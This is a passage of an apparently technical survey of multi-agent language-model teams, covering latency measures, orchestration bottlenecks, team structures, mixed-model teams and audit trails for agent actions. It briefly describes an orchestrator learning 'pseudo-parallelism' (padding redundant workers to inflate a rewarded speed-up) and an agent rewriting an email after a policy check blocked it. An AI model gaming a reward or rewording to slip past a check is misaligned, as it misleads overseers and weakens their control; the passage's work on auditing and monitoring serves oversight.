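*Optimize Once, Execute Fast* (2026), by a separate group, retests LAMaS and introduces a competing method called LAWA. LAWA starts with a team's workflow and looks for agents to remove, or for dependencies to cut so that two agents can run in parallel. It plans with each agent's 95th-percentile time. This is cautious because several agents are rarely slow in the same run, so adding these times along a path usually overstates the path's own 95th percentile.

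On seven benchmarks with a Qwen3 model, LAWA was the fastest of eleven methods and LAMaS was second. They differed by less than 0.7 seconds on five of the seven. But LAMaS had an average accuracy rank of 7.9, ahead of only a randomly ordered chain of agents. The developers of a competing method ran this test, so it isn't a neutral evaluation of LAMaS.

### Critical steps and padded traces

Elapsed time depends on hardware and on how busy the server is, so researchers sometimes count steps instead. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, use three measures for a main agent that sends out batches of workers:

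- sequential cost: the main agent's steps plus every worker's steps
- critical steps: the main agent's steps plus, for each batch, the steps of the worker that took the most
- speed-up: sequential cost divided by critical steps

A step here is a tool call. If the main agent takes 5 steps and its three workers take 8, 10 and 25, running everything in sequence takes 48 steps. With the workers running in parallel, there are 30 critical steps, 5 from the main agent and 25 from the longest-running worker, so the speed-up is 1.6.

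If the main agent adds two workers that merely repeat the 25-step search, the sequential step count rises to 98 and the calculated speed-up doubles to about 3.3. But the critical steps stay at 30, and the team finishes no sooner. Moonshot used critical steps when training Kimi K2.5 to run agents in parallel because an extra worker reduces that count only if it shortens the slowest branch.

Zhang calls the padding "pseudo-parallelism" and warns that an orchestrator may learn it if training rewards parallel work. Moonshot rewarded both parallel work and finished subtasks during training, but phased out these rewards so that the final model would be optimized only for the task.

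The number of agents running at once is an even weaker measure of progress. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems. Kimi K2.5 had the most workers running at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most with only a moderate number. However, *SwarmBench* measured the saving as serial time divided by actual time, so redundant workers could inflate that figure too.

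Counting critical steps can misrepresent delay because steps vary in duration. A worker that makes ten one-second searches has more steps than one that makes four ten-second searches, but the second worker delays the team four times as long. An agent can also reduce its count by packing more work into each step or by giving up early. Wu and colleagues therefore interpret the measure alongside answer quality and total tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, their training method reduced critical steps by 24.5% and raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points compared with a method that gave every agent the same credit.

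Fewer critical steps can mean a shorter wait. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* reports that in large-scale searches, a single agent needed 3 to 4.5 times as many critical steps as the swarm, and that the swarm cut execution time by a factor of up to 4.5. These are the company's own figures, and they come from a task that is easy to divide.

### Recording every layer at once

An agent's log can show that a model call was slow without showing why. In *Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems*, Lamagna, Cabellos and colleagues (2026) recorded the application, the model server, the software containers and the network together. All four layers shared timestamps and agent names, so the researchers could match a slow call to what the server and network were doing at that moment.

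Teams with four recruited agents, running on a small Llama model, completed 500 runs in each of three arrangements. In the sequential arrangement, agents spoke in turn. In the star, one agent proposed a solution and the others reviewed it in parallel. In the full mesh, all agents messaged one another at the same time.

| Discussion stage | Sequential | Star | Full mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 81.1 s | 105.0 s | 31.6 s |
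| Model calls per run | 14.0 | 16.2 | 30.0 |
| Tokens per call | 1,800 | 2,700 | 1,100 |
| Median call latency | 4.9 s | 8.7 s | 2.8 s |
| 95th-percentile call latency | 10.4 s | 23.9 s | 5.1 s |
| Median time to first token | 0.13 s | 0.23 s | 0.10 s |
| Most calls in progress at once | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The star took 30% longer than the sequential team despite its parallel reviews. Its calls used more tokens and its slowest calls took longer, and a parallel round lasts as long as its slowest call. The full mesh made twice as many calls as the sequential team but finished in well under half the time, so the steep growth in turns with team size doesn't necessarily mean a longer wait. However, the full mesh's calls were much shorter and the study didn't measure answer quality, so these times don't show that the full mesh is the better design.

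The first token arrived quickly in all three arrangements, so most of the delay came after the model had started to write. Lamagna and colleagues had deliberately given the server spare capacity. It could handle eight calls at once, and no arrangement made more than five at a time.

The study also shows how much a few extreme values can affect a mean. It reports the sequential team's mean gap between calls as 4.83 seconds in one place and 6.23 in another, probably because only one of them excludes the longest gaps. The corresponding medians are nearly the same, at 4.49 and 4.56 seconds.

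### The orchestrator or the model server?

A central orchestrator becomes the bottleneck when workers finish jobs faster than it can read their reports and assign new ones. If each job takes a worker *w* seconds and then needs *h* seconds of the orchestrator's time, about 1 + *w*/*h* workers will keep the orchestrator fully busy. With 60-second jobs and 5 seconds of orchestrator time per job, that is 13 workers. Adding more would mostly lengthen the queue. Because real jobs vary in length, queues will begin to form with fewer than 13 workers.

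Larger jobs and shorter reports both raise the limit. A second level of management can also help, though it adds a decision to each job's path, as in the simulated factory.

The model server becomes the bottleneck when agents send more requests than it can process. The critical-path formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that each step can start as soon as its inputs are ready. Suppose the server in the opening example can handle only two workers at a time. If the 30-second worker starts first, the run still takes 40 seconds. If it starts last, it waits 10 seconds for a slot and the run takes 50 seconds. Speeding up the 10-second worker would then shorten the run, because the slowest worker is waiting for its slot. When requests have to wait for the server, the analysis should therefore treat that wait as a dependency.

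A server can be a bottleneck even when its average load is low. More than half of the star team's requests came within 50 milliseconds of the previous one, so the server received them in bursts. Two full-mesh teams sharing the server could also have sent ten calls at once, two more than it could handle.

| Sign | Overloaded orchestrator | Overloaded model server |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | Normal | Rises for all agents |
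| Calls in progress at the server | Below the limit | At the limit |
| Reports waiting | Pile up while the orchestrator is working | May pile up too, because the orchestrator's own calls are slow |
| Effect of running the team alone on the server | Little change | Much faster |

Kushwaha and colleagues ran several maintenance workflows at once and attributed the failures mainly to overloaded model servers and other shared services. A single workflow took 95 seconds on average, and none failed. With five at once, the average time rose to 266 seconds, and an average of 0.4 workflows failed. With 20, the average time fell to 19.7 seconds, but an average of 19.6 workflows failed. Latency figures from a stress test should therefore cover only successful runs and be reported alongside the number of failures.

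## Comparing centralised, hierarchical, peer-based and mixed-model teams

The best way to compare team structures is to give the same work to teams that differ only in their rules. Wang and colleagues did this with DESBench, their simulated factory.

### How the factory works

The main version has one Plant agent, five Area agents and twelve Cell agents, with the Cells divided unevenly among the Areas. Each of ten jobs must pass through four processing stages, so a complete run contains 40 operations. Moving a job between Cells takes time, full buffers block the jobs behind them, and the factory has budgets for energy and carbon. A bad assignment may therefore cause trouble only much later, when the job reaches a crowded part of the factory.

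Wang and colleagues wrote three scenarios. The first gives the agents many routes to choose from. The second makes a few Cells faster than the rest, which gives agents a reason to send everything there. In the third, the slow Cells come late in the route, so the drawbacks of an early choice may appear only near the end. They ran each scenario with ten random seeds on three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5) and two frameworks (LangGraph and AgentScope). Each combination of structure, model and framework had 30 runs, for a total of 720.

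Agents act only when an event calls for a decision, such as a job arriving or a machine breaking down. The software sends the agent a short description of what it can see and a numbered list of legal actions, and the agent replies with one number. Four counts describe the coordination in a run:

- decision steps: the points at which the simulation stopped for agents to choose an action
- protocol messages: the messages that the rules generate between agents, such as assignments and refusals
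- model-made decisions: the actions that the language model chose
- fallback decisions: the safe actions that the software used when the model's reply was not legal

The last two should add up to roughly the first. In some rows they come to slightly more, presumably because two agents sometimes decide at the same step. (DESBench also keeps records of contracts and activations, which are more useful for an audit.)

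### One model under four sets of rules

These are the averages per run for GPT-5.4 on LangGraph. Tardiness is the total lateness of the completed jobs, in units of simulated time.

| | Centralised | Hierarchical | Peer-based | Holonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision steps | 118.0 | 190.7 | 331.1 | 128.8 |
| Protocol messages | 118.0 | 115.1 | 471.2 | 90.3 |
| Model-made decisions | 117.9 | 191.5 | 330.3 | 129.8 |
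| Fallback decisions | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Jobs completed, out of 10 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 2.8 |
| Operations completed, out of 40 | 39.2 | 37.9 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| Tardiness | 255.6 | 156.9 | 154.0 | 30.7 |
| Budget violations | 32.4 | 57.2 | 57.7 | 5.3 |
| Runs that broke off early | 3% | 13% | 0% | 93% |

The holonic team sent the fewest messages but also did the least work. Per completed job, the centralised team sent about 12 messages (118.0 / 9.8), the hierarchical team 13, the peer-based team 47 and the holonic team 32. This measure slightly overstates the holonic team's overhead because it leaves out work on partly finished jobs, of which that team had many. Per completed operation, the four teams sent 3.0, 3.0, 11.8 and 5.4 messages respectively.

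The hierarchy's extra overhead shows up in the number of decision steps, which include the Areas' extra choices, but not in the number of messages. The centralised team took 3.0 decision steps per completed operation, the hierarchical team 5.0, the peer-based team 8.3 and the holonic team 7.7. Since nearly every decision requires a call to the model, decision steps are probably a better guide than message counts to what a team costs to run.

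The hierarchical team made extra decisions but had 39% less tardiness than the centralised team. However, it had 77% more budget violations, and more of its runs stopped early. The peer-based team had about the same tardiness and violations as the hierarchical team and finished every job, but it needed four times as many messages. The extra messages could be worthwhile in a factory where an unfinished job is expensive.

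The holonic team's tardiness is misleading because it covers only completed jobs. Another DESBench measure adds the lateness of unfinished jobs, but it raises the holonic total only to 48.4 because most of the runs stopped so early that few unfinished jobs were overdue.

Wang and colleagues also say holonic teams have the best record on budget violations, and suggest that local control makes agents cautious. A simpler explanation is that these teams did less than half the work. With Gemini, the holonic team completed 9.0 jobs and had 51.0 violations, close to the hierarchical team's 54.7.

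Results from a smaller version of the factory, with three Areas, nine Cells and three stages per job, give more reason for doubt. There, GPT-5.4's holonic team spent 61.3 units of time over its energy limit, compared with 5.0 for the centralised team. The hierarchical team had more violations than the centralised team in the larger factory, but fewer in the smaller one (13.0 against 22.2). The reduction in tardiness held up much better, with hierarchical and peer-based teams both cutting it by more than two-thirds in the smaller factory.

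The results from these two factories don't clearly support Wang and colleagues' claim that centralised teams cope badly as the work gets harder. From the smaller factory to the larger one, tardiness rose by 139 for GPT-5.4's centralised team and by 120 for its hierarchical team, but the hierarchical team's increase was proportionally much larger.

### Does the structure matter more than the model?

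Wang and colleagues conclude that structure is the main source of variation, and that the model and the framework usually matter less. They are right about the framework. For example, Gemini's holonic results on LangGraph and AgentScope match to every published decimal place. The LangGraph results show that the model matters more.

| Messages per run (jobs completed) | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen 3.5 |
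|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 118.0 (9.8) | 120.0 (10.0) | 118.3 (9.8) |
| Hierarchical | 115.1 (9.2) | 118.4 (9.7) | 104.5 (7.7) |
| Peer-based | 471.2 (10.0) | 244.9 (9.8) | 243.0 (8.6) |
| Holonic | 90.3 (2.8) | 118.8 (9.0) | 63.8 (3.1) |

In a two-way analysis of variance of these twelve averages, structure accounts for 74% of the variation in messages, the model for 7%, and the pairing of the two for 19%. For completed jobs, the shares are 62%, 16% and 22%.

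Wang and colleagues' claim holds on average, but the average is little help to someone considering a holonic team, which finishes nine out of ten jobs with Gemini and fewer than three out of ten with GPT-5.4. The model matters least in centralised teams, where the rules leave the Cells no real choice.

The message counts also show how much of the traffic comes from the rules. In the larger factory, Gemini's centralised team completed all 40 operations with exactly 120 messages, or three per operation. In the smaller factory, which has 30 operations, every centralised and hierarchical team sent exactly 90.0 messages, whatever the model. These counts don't measure how well the agents coordinated, because the rules fixed the number of messages for any team that completed the work.

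Peer-based teams seem to need at least six messages per operation, or 240 in the larger factory. Gemini barely exceeded this minimum, but GPT-5.4 exceeded it by 231. The extra messages probably came from Cells refusing contracts, which set off more bidding. DESBench's list of measures doesn't include refusals, so it is hard to be sure.

Refusals would also explain an odd result in the smaller factory, where Gemini's hierarchical and holonic teams on LangGraph have the same averages on all fifteen main measures. Most likely, Gemini's Cells never refused any work, so the holonic team behaved like a hierarchy. Anyone comparing structures should therefore log how often agents use the powers the rules give them, because two structures that differ only in an unused power will work the same way.

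DESBench omits much of the overhead of language-model teams. Its agents return one number and no prose, so they can't write vague instructions or fill one another's contexts with long reports. A mediator also runs the bidding in the peer-based team, so the results may not apply to agents that negotiate freely. And because DESBench has no single-agent baseline, it can show how much more overhead one structure has than another, but not how much the factory gains from using a team.

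### Giving a manager the power to demand revisions

An agent that writes prose can respond to authority in ways that the factory can't capture. The laptop experiment by Agachan and colleagues tests this with two teams that differ only in the Manager's authority. Each team has a Researcher, an Analyst, a Writer, a Critic and a Manager. In the flat team, the Manager passes the work along and may comment on it. In the hierarchical team, the Manager can also reject a worker's output and order a revision, up to twice per run.

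| Average per report | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 49,370 | 74,781 |
| Time | 210 s | 282 s |
| Usefulness, out of 5 | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 | 3.30 | 5.03 |

The hierarchical team took 34% longer, and the language-model judges mildly preferred the flat team's reports for both usefulness (p = 0.009) and clarity (p = 0.030).

Revision accounts for only part of the extra tokens. The hierarchical Manager reads the whole blackboard after every step, while the flat Manager reads only the latest output, so the teams differ in how much the Manager reads as well as in what it may order. The published totals don't separate the effects of these two differences. A cleaner experiment would give both Managers the same material to read.

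The successive drafts are the best evidence of how the orders affected the writing. The hierarchical Writer's first draft had about as many hedging words as the flat team's report. After an order to revise, the second draft had 1.95 more hedging words per 1,000 words. The typical revision kept 88% of the previous draft, so the Writer mostly qualified its claims rather than reworking them. This comparison doesn't rely on the judges, but a word count can't distinguish evasion from reasonable caution.

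Whether revision made the reports worse is less certain. Each revision was associated with a 0.14-point drop in clarity, but the Manager chose what to send back and may have ordered more revisions of weak drafts. Excluding the three runs in which the Manager asked for a third revision cuts the drop by about half. Two human raters also compared the reports on 20 of the laptops and chose the flat team's report in 21 of 39 decisions, close to an even split.

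The Manager also had few factual errors to catch. In a stricter check, 85 of the 86 reports had every specification right. Agachan and colleagues recommend basing revisions on failed checks, such as a missing section or an unsupported claim, rather than on a Manager's general impression of quality. That seems sensible, but they didn't test it.

### What self-organisation costs

Some designers leave the agents to work out their own structure. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, measured what this costs. They express a group's cost as the number of independent agents that the same output tokens would pay for:

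n = output tokens the group used / average output tokens of one independent agent

If one agent typically writes 1,000 tokens and a group writes 8,000, He et al. compare the group with eight agents working separately. This matches each group's token budget to that of the separate agents, but the groups themselves used very different numbers of tokens.

He and colleagues tested groups of four agents on HiddenBench, a set of decisions with three options each. The facts that all the agents share favour a wrong option, and the agents can identify the right one only by combining the facts each holds privately. To study self-organisation, they let each agent read just one message or give this reading allowance to another agent. An agent that collected enough allowances could read everything and become a hub. In the designed version, one agent had all the allowances from the start.

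| Group of four Qwen3.8-27B agents | Accuracy | Cost in independent agents | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfers allowed | 0.496 | 20.3 | 40.9 |
| Self-organised | 0.677 | 21.3 | 31.5 |
| Self-organised after a planning round | 0.822 | 18.3 | 22.3 |
| Designed hub | 0.863 | 11.3 | 13.1 |

The self-organised group spent nearly twice as much as the designed hub and was right less often. To see why, He and colleagues classified every turn in groups that had a planning round. A turn counts as waiting if the agent calls no tool, only waits, or holds back its answer. It counts as negotiation if the agent transfers an allowance, or posts or reads messages before its reading period opens. All other turns count as work. Waiting took 26% of the tokens, negotiation 41%, and work the remaining third. The waiting share may be overstated, because it includes turns in which an agent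 thinks about the problem without calling a tool.

Self-organisation can't explain the whole difference in cost, however, because the group that couldn't transfer allowances spent almost as much. Part of the difference probably comes from the experiment's rule that all answers are held back until the sixteenth step unless an agent that has read every private fact posts its analysis. A designed hub can post that analysis early and let the others finish, while a group without a hub has to keep running.

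Telling the agents how to organise removed much of the overhead. When the model wrote the group's instructions from the task rules, accuracy reached 0.879 with an overhead of 9.2 agents, on a slightly smaller set of tasks. Without the limit on reading, a group whose members simply forwarded their private facts reached 0.959 with an overhead of 6.2 agents. The limit is useful for studying how hubs form, but few designers would impose it on a real team.

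As in the factory, the model determined whether the agents used their freedom. Qwen3.8-27B formed a hub in about a third of its runs, gpt-oss-120b in 4.5%, and the other four models never did.

### Several meanings of "centralised"

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that self-organising teams beat centralised ones. The winning team had 16 agents that worked in a fixed order. Each read the finished work of those before it, then chose its own role or sat out. On three models, this team scored 12% to 14% higher than a centralised team on complex planning tasks, according to a language-model judge.

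The disagreement is partly about words. Central agents in these studies have quite different jobs.

| Study | What the central agent does |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Picks a Cell for each operation and picks again after a failure |
| Kim and colleagues | Assigns work, reads the reports and may assign more, over several rounds |
| Dochkina | Gives each agent a role once, before the work starts |
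| He and colleagues (designed hub) | Reads all the facts and sends the others its analysis |

Dochkina's coordinator never sees the results, so it can't correct anything, and its workers can't see one another's work. In the fixed-order team, every agent after the first builds on finished work. The experiment therefore changes both who is in charge and what information the agents have, and either could explain the fixed-order team's higher score. It doesn't show that self-organising teams would beat an orchestrator that reads reports and sends work back.

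The fixed order also takes longer because its 16 agents make 16 model calls, one after another. The coordinator's team makes 17 calls, but 16 of them run in parallel, so the critical path is two calls long. If every call takes the same time, the fixed-order team takes eight times as long.

Like Wang and colleagues, Dochkina argues that how agents coordinate matters more than which model they use, and says that coordination explains 44% of the variation in quality while model choice explains about 14%. But the 44% is the gap between the best and worst of four protocols on GPT-4.1 mini (0.724 against 0.503), not a share of variation, so including a worse protocol would have raised it. The gap between models depends just as much on which ones are compared. It is about 9% between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 in the fixed-order team, but 174% between the best and worst of four models in another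 of Dochkina's experiments.

Dochkina also found that the effect of letting agents choose their own roles depends on the model. In a test with eight agents, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.5% and lowered GLM-5's by 9.6%. But GLM-5 did 12% better in the fixed-order team than under the coordinator. It seems to have chosen roles well when it could see what the other agents had already done.

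### Teams that mix models

How well a mixed-model team appears to perform depends on the baseline. Suppose a team of cheap models scores 40% at $1 per task, a team of expensive models scores 60% at $3, and a mixed team scores 52% at $1.50. The mixed team scores 8 points below the expensive team and 2 points above the average of the cheap and expensive teams. Sending a quarter of the tasks to the expensive team and the rest to the cheap one would also cost $1.50 per task but would score 45%, 7 points below the mixed team. Published studies use all three baselines, which is one reason they disagree.

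Kim and colleagues compared 13 mixed-model teams on web research with a demanding baseline, teams made up entirely of the stronger model. The centralised mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below that baseline, and the decentralised ones scored 2.0 points above it. Kim and colleagues attribute most of that small gain to the stronger model in each mix. They call the trials preliminary, and 13 teams are too few to conclude much about any particular pairing.

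In centralised teams, the position of the weaker model seems to matter. In all three model families, these teams did better with strong workers under a weak orchestrator than with weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, strong workers under a weak orchestrator scored 0.42, compared with 0.32 for a team of only strong models. With OpenAI's and Google's models, mixing strong and weak models lowered the score of centralised teams. A plausible explanation is that in web research the workers do the searching, and the orchestrator can't combine facts they haven't found.

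But weak workers aren't always a mistake. *Dr. MAS* (2026), a study of training agent teams by reinforcement learning, assigned checking to a 7-billion-parameter model and searching and answering to 3-billion-parameter models. The team performed about as well as one that used the larger model throughout, with 31.6% less latency and 41.8% lower cost. The smaller model costs a fifth as much per token, so the saving suggests it handled about half the tokens. These agents had been trained for their roles, unlike those Kim and colleagues used, which may be why the smaller workers performed well.

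None of these results shows whether coordination is harder for mixed teams. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) comes closer, because it scores coordination separately from the basic tasks. It compares each of six mixed teams with the average of the same models in single-model teams. All six scored lower on coordination, by an average of 3.3 percentage points, but most scored higher on the basic tasks. Five of the six were within 0.8 points of their baseline overall, so neither effect would be visible from the total score alone. Giving the same three models different roles also changed the results for one team, so a single arrangement isn't a fair test of a mix.

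Mixed-model teams can also have an advantage without coordinating. On a set of formal logic questions, *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that mixed groups of four or more agents beat equally large groups of the best single model by up to 14.28 percentage points. The mixed groups did better in simple votes as well as in debates. Voters exchange no messages, so the mixed groups' advantage in votes probably comes from different models making different mistakes. A study that credits a mixed team's gain to discussion should therefore include a vote among the same models.

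Many comparisons lack such a baseline. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined a study by Zhang and colleagues in which each call in a debate went at random to GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B. The mixed debates beat the average of the two single-model debates in all four frameworks, but they beat the better of the two in only three and lost to it in the fourth. The published results include neither the tokens used nor a vote over repeated answers, so the gain may disappear when token budgets are equal.

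*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) compares mixed teams at equal cost, using the calculation from the example above. It pairs one model as planner with another as executor and sets this baseline:

baseline accuracy = A₁ + (A₂ − A₁) × (C − C₁) / (C₂ − C₁)

Here A₁ and C₁ are the accuracy and cost of one single-model team, A₂ and C₂ are those of the other, and C is the cost of the mixed team. In the example, this gives 40 + 20 × 0.5 / 2 = 45%. The best mixed teams beat the baseline by 27.8 points on MCP-Atlas, 16.7 on IMO-AnswerBench and 12.4 on MedAgent-Bench. These are the largest gains on each benchmark, so a typical pair probably gained less, and choosing the best of many pairs favours pairs that scored well by chance. Even so, mixing models can clearly help when each has a suitable role.

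## Checking that the audit trail is complete

A trace that misses events can distort a comparison between teams. Suppose a centralised team's trace contains 95 messages and a peer-based team's contains 88. If the first trace captured 95% of its team's messages and the second only 80%, the centralised team sent about 100 messages and the peer-based team about 110, which reverses the ranking.

An audit trail has to support more than a count. Someone who had no part in the run must be able to use it to establish who did what, on whose authority and with what result. Checking one involves three separate questions:

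- Did the system record every event?
- Can an auditor tie each action to an agent and to whoever authorised it?
- Could someone have altered the record without anyone noticing?

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. A log might list every file deletion without showing which agent ordered it. A digital signature can show that nobody has edited a log, even if the log left out half the run.

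### Estimating trace completeness

Trace completeness is a simple ratio:

trace completeness = events recorded / events that occurred

The trace supplies the number of events recorded, but it can't supply the number that occurred, because it has no entry for an event it missed. That number needs a second source, such as one of these:

- planted events: the tester makes the agents send messages or call tools a known number of times, with a unique marker in each, and then searches the trace for the markers
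- tool-side logs: a database, search engine or file server keeps its own list of the calls it received
- network capture: a separate program records the traffic between machines, which can show that a call took place even if encryption hides its contents

If a tester plants 50 events and finds 46 of them in the trace, the trace's estimated completeness is 92%. With so few events, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%. The estimate also covers only the kinds of event that the tester planted.

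Tool-side logs record real work, but they can miss events too. In the following invented run, an analyst has matched the agents' trace against the tools' logs.

| Tool calls | In the tools' logs | Not in the tools' logs |
|---|---|---|
| In the agents' trace | 920 | 20 |
| Not in the agents' trace | 80 | Unknown |

The trace contains 920 of the 1,000 calls that the tools logged, or 92%. It also contains 20 calls that are missing from the tools' logs. Including those 20 in the count would overstate the trace's completeness as 94%.

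A method that ecologists use to count animals from two rounds of trapping can estimate how many calls are missing from both records. If the two records miss calls independently, the total is about 940 × 1,000 / 920 = 1,022. The two records together contain 1,020 different calls, so about two calls are probably missing from both. But a crash might wipe out both records of the same call, and then the total would be higher and the trace less than 92% complete.

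The 20 calls that appear only in the trace also need checking. Some may have failed before they reached the tool, or the agents' software may have logged calls it never made.

An overall figure can hide a serious gap. Suppose the log has 700 searches and 300 shell commands, and the trace contains 695 of the searches and 225 of the shell commands. The trace is 92% complete overall, but only 75% complete for shell commands, compared with 99% for searches. It would be good enough for studying how the team did its research, but not for finding out who changed a file. Destefanis and Aste's study of coding teams had a gap of this kind, because its network left out file operations in the shell. Rare but important events, such as payments and approvals, need their own completeness figures.

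### Five conditions for an audit

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict.

| Condition | What the auditor asks | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record, and share of the necessary fields that survive for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases in the record, and how much is missing |
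| Policy checkability | Did it break a rule? | Share of rules that the record can settle, and the delay before a violation comes to light |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain of responsibility, and the average length of the chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Strength of the protection against changes, and the time it takes to verify |

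Trace completeness is roughly the share of relevant actions that the log records. A log can score 100% and still be of little use, for example if it lists every database call but omits the queries and results.

Lifecycle coverage concerns the steps around an action. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the email and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent sent it normally or was trying to get round the check. A phase missing from the log may not have happened, or the software may not have recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase may help, but leave this as an open problem. Logging each skipped phase as skipped would also help.

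For policy checkability, a rule can have three results: the agent complied, the agent violated it, or the record doesn't contain enough information to tell. Suppose a team has ten rules, four of which require a person's approval. If the log has no field for approvals, only six of the rules can be checked, however many entries the log contains. The framework covers only rules that software can check from recorded fields, which excludes, for example, a rule against revealing anything that might identify a customer.

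Attributing responsibility gets harder as a team adds handovers. The chain may run from a user to an orchestrator, a worker, an add-on and an outside service. If the system records each link 95% of the time, independently of the others, the record is complete 90% of the time for a chain of two links and 81% of the time for a chain of four. In a debate, several agents may have shaped the result together, so the auditor needs every message that led to it, along with its sender and recipients.

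Nian and colleagues grade evidence integrity from 0 to 3:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change an entry without detection.
- Level 1: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but nothing protects the contents of each one.
- Level 2: each entry is linked to the one before by a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, so changing an entry breaks the links after it.
- Level 3: the system also signs entries or batches digitally, so an outsider can verify them without relying on the system itself.

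Even Level 3 can't show whether the software failed to log an event. Someone could also delete the newest entries from a chain, and the shortened chain would still pass the check unless an outsider held a copy of the latest fingerprint.

The conditions depend on one another. An auditor can't rely on the rest of the record if it lacks integrity, and can't check whether the rules were followed unless the record includes the actions and their context. The paper formally defines a system as auditable if it passes a threshold on each of the main measures, but doesn't say what those thresholds should be. A claim that a system is auditable should therefore include the thresholds its developers chose.

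### Evidence that the conditions are practical

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three studies, all of which use tools from their own group.

The first is a scan of the code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner reported 617 security findings. It rated 269 of them critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% involved tools that accept input from the language model without checking it.

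These findings are weak evidence about audit trails, because the scan didn't run the agents or measure what share of their actions reached a log. The argument that a system can't produce trustworthy records if its tools accept unchecked input is plausible, but a project with this flaw could still log every call.

The evidence on how much good records slow agents down is more direct. Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record, which meets Level 3. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model call typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds, so the delay would be hard to notice. Waiting for a person to review a call could take much longer.

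Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its main weakness for teams is that it records which agent made a call and in which session, but not the full chain of agents that led to the call. A signed record of a worker's action may therefore not show which agent assigned the work.

The third study tests a way to identify which agent wrote which part of a document when the logs are gone. The method, implicit execution tracing, has each agent leave a faint statistical pattern in its choice of words, which an auditor with the keys can detect. In teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent.

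With all agent identifiers removed, the reported agent-level attribution was only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The other methods scored well below that, so the measure presumably requires more than naming one agent, but the result still shows that attribution without identifiers can be poor.

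Implicit execution tracing has to be in place before the run. It recovers who wrote the text and the order in which the parts appear, but not who messaged whom or whether anyone approved an action, so it is a useful backup for a log but can't replace one.

These studies test separate tools, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully audited a single working system. They propose that developers publish an "Auditability Card" with six answers, one for each condition and one on what happens if logs are missing. For Aegis, the sixth answer is that it has no built-in way to recover missing logs.

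The wider literature has similar gaps. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and what evidence they rely on. It found no benchmark that tests the complete chain, and few systems that report protection against tampering. The survey selected works by following citations from 15 starting points, so it may have missed some. It also lists a unified trace format as an open problem. Without one, two systems that both report 95% completeness may be counting different events.

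The survey also points out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. A complete trace might show that an agent read a report before approving a payment, but someone would still have to read the report to find out whether it supported the payment.

### Reconciling a ledger of contracts

In a team, many of the events that matter most to an auditor are assignments. The simulated factory built by Wang and colleagues, DESBench, treats each assignment as a contract and keeps several counts for checking what became of it:

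- activation records: how often the software called on an agent to act, with the agent, the cause, the time and the context
- settlement events: entries in the trace that follows contracts towards their close
- settled contracts: contracts that had closed by the end of the run
- open contracts: contracts that hadn't closed by the end of the run
- completed but unsettled contracts: contracts whose work was finished but which hadn't closed
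- decision source: whether an action came from the model or from the software's safe fallback, with a separate count of times when no legal action was available

Wang and colleagues interpret open contracts as a sign of "coordination leakage" and completed but unsettled contracts as a sign that settlement is lagging behind the work. In an invented ledger of 100 contracts, with 82 settled, 5 refused, 3 failed and 10 open, an auditor might therefore treat the 10 open contracts as a sign of leakage.

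1. Add up the statuses. The total is 82 + 5 + 3 + 10 = 100, so the ledger is at least consistent with itself.
2. Look for the 10 open contracts in the workers' own logs. Six have a finished result, so they are completed but unsettled. One was still in progress when the run ended. The other three have no entry after the assignment, and the workers may never have received them.
3. Look for the result behind each of the 82 settled contracts. The auditor finds 80. For the other two, either the result has gone missing or an agent closed the contract without doing the work.
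4. Check the eight refused and failed contracts. All eight have a matching refusal or error message, but only seven have a later contract for the same work. The team seems to have dropped the eighth piece of work.
5. Search in the other direction, for results in the workers' logs that match no contract. There are four, so the team made at least 104 assignments.

| Contracts after reconciliation | Number |
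|---|---|
| Settled, with a result | 80 |
| Refused or failed, with a message | 8 |
| Settled, with no result | 2 |
| Completed but unsettled | 6 |
| Still in progress | 1 |
| No entry after the assignment | 3 |
| Missing from the ledger | 4 |
| Total | 104 |

The ledger listed 90 of 100 contracts as closed. After reconciliation, the auditor can confirm 88 of 104, or 85%. The ledger is at most 96% complete (100 / 104), because other assignments may be missing from both the ledger and the workers' logs.

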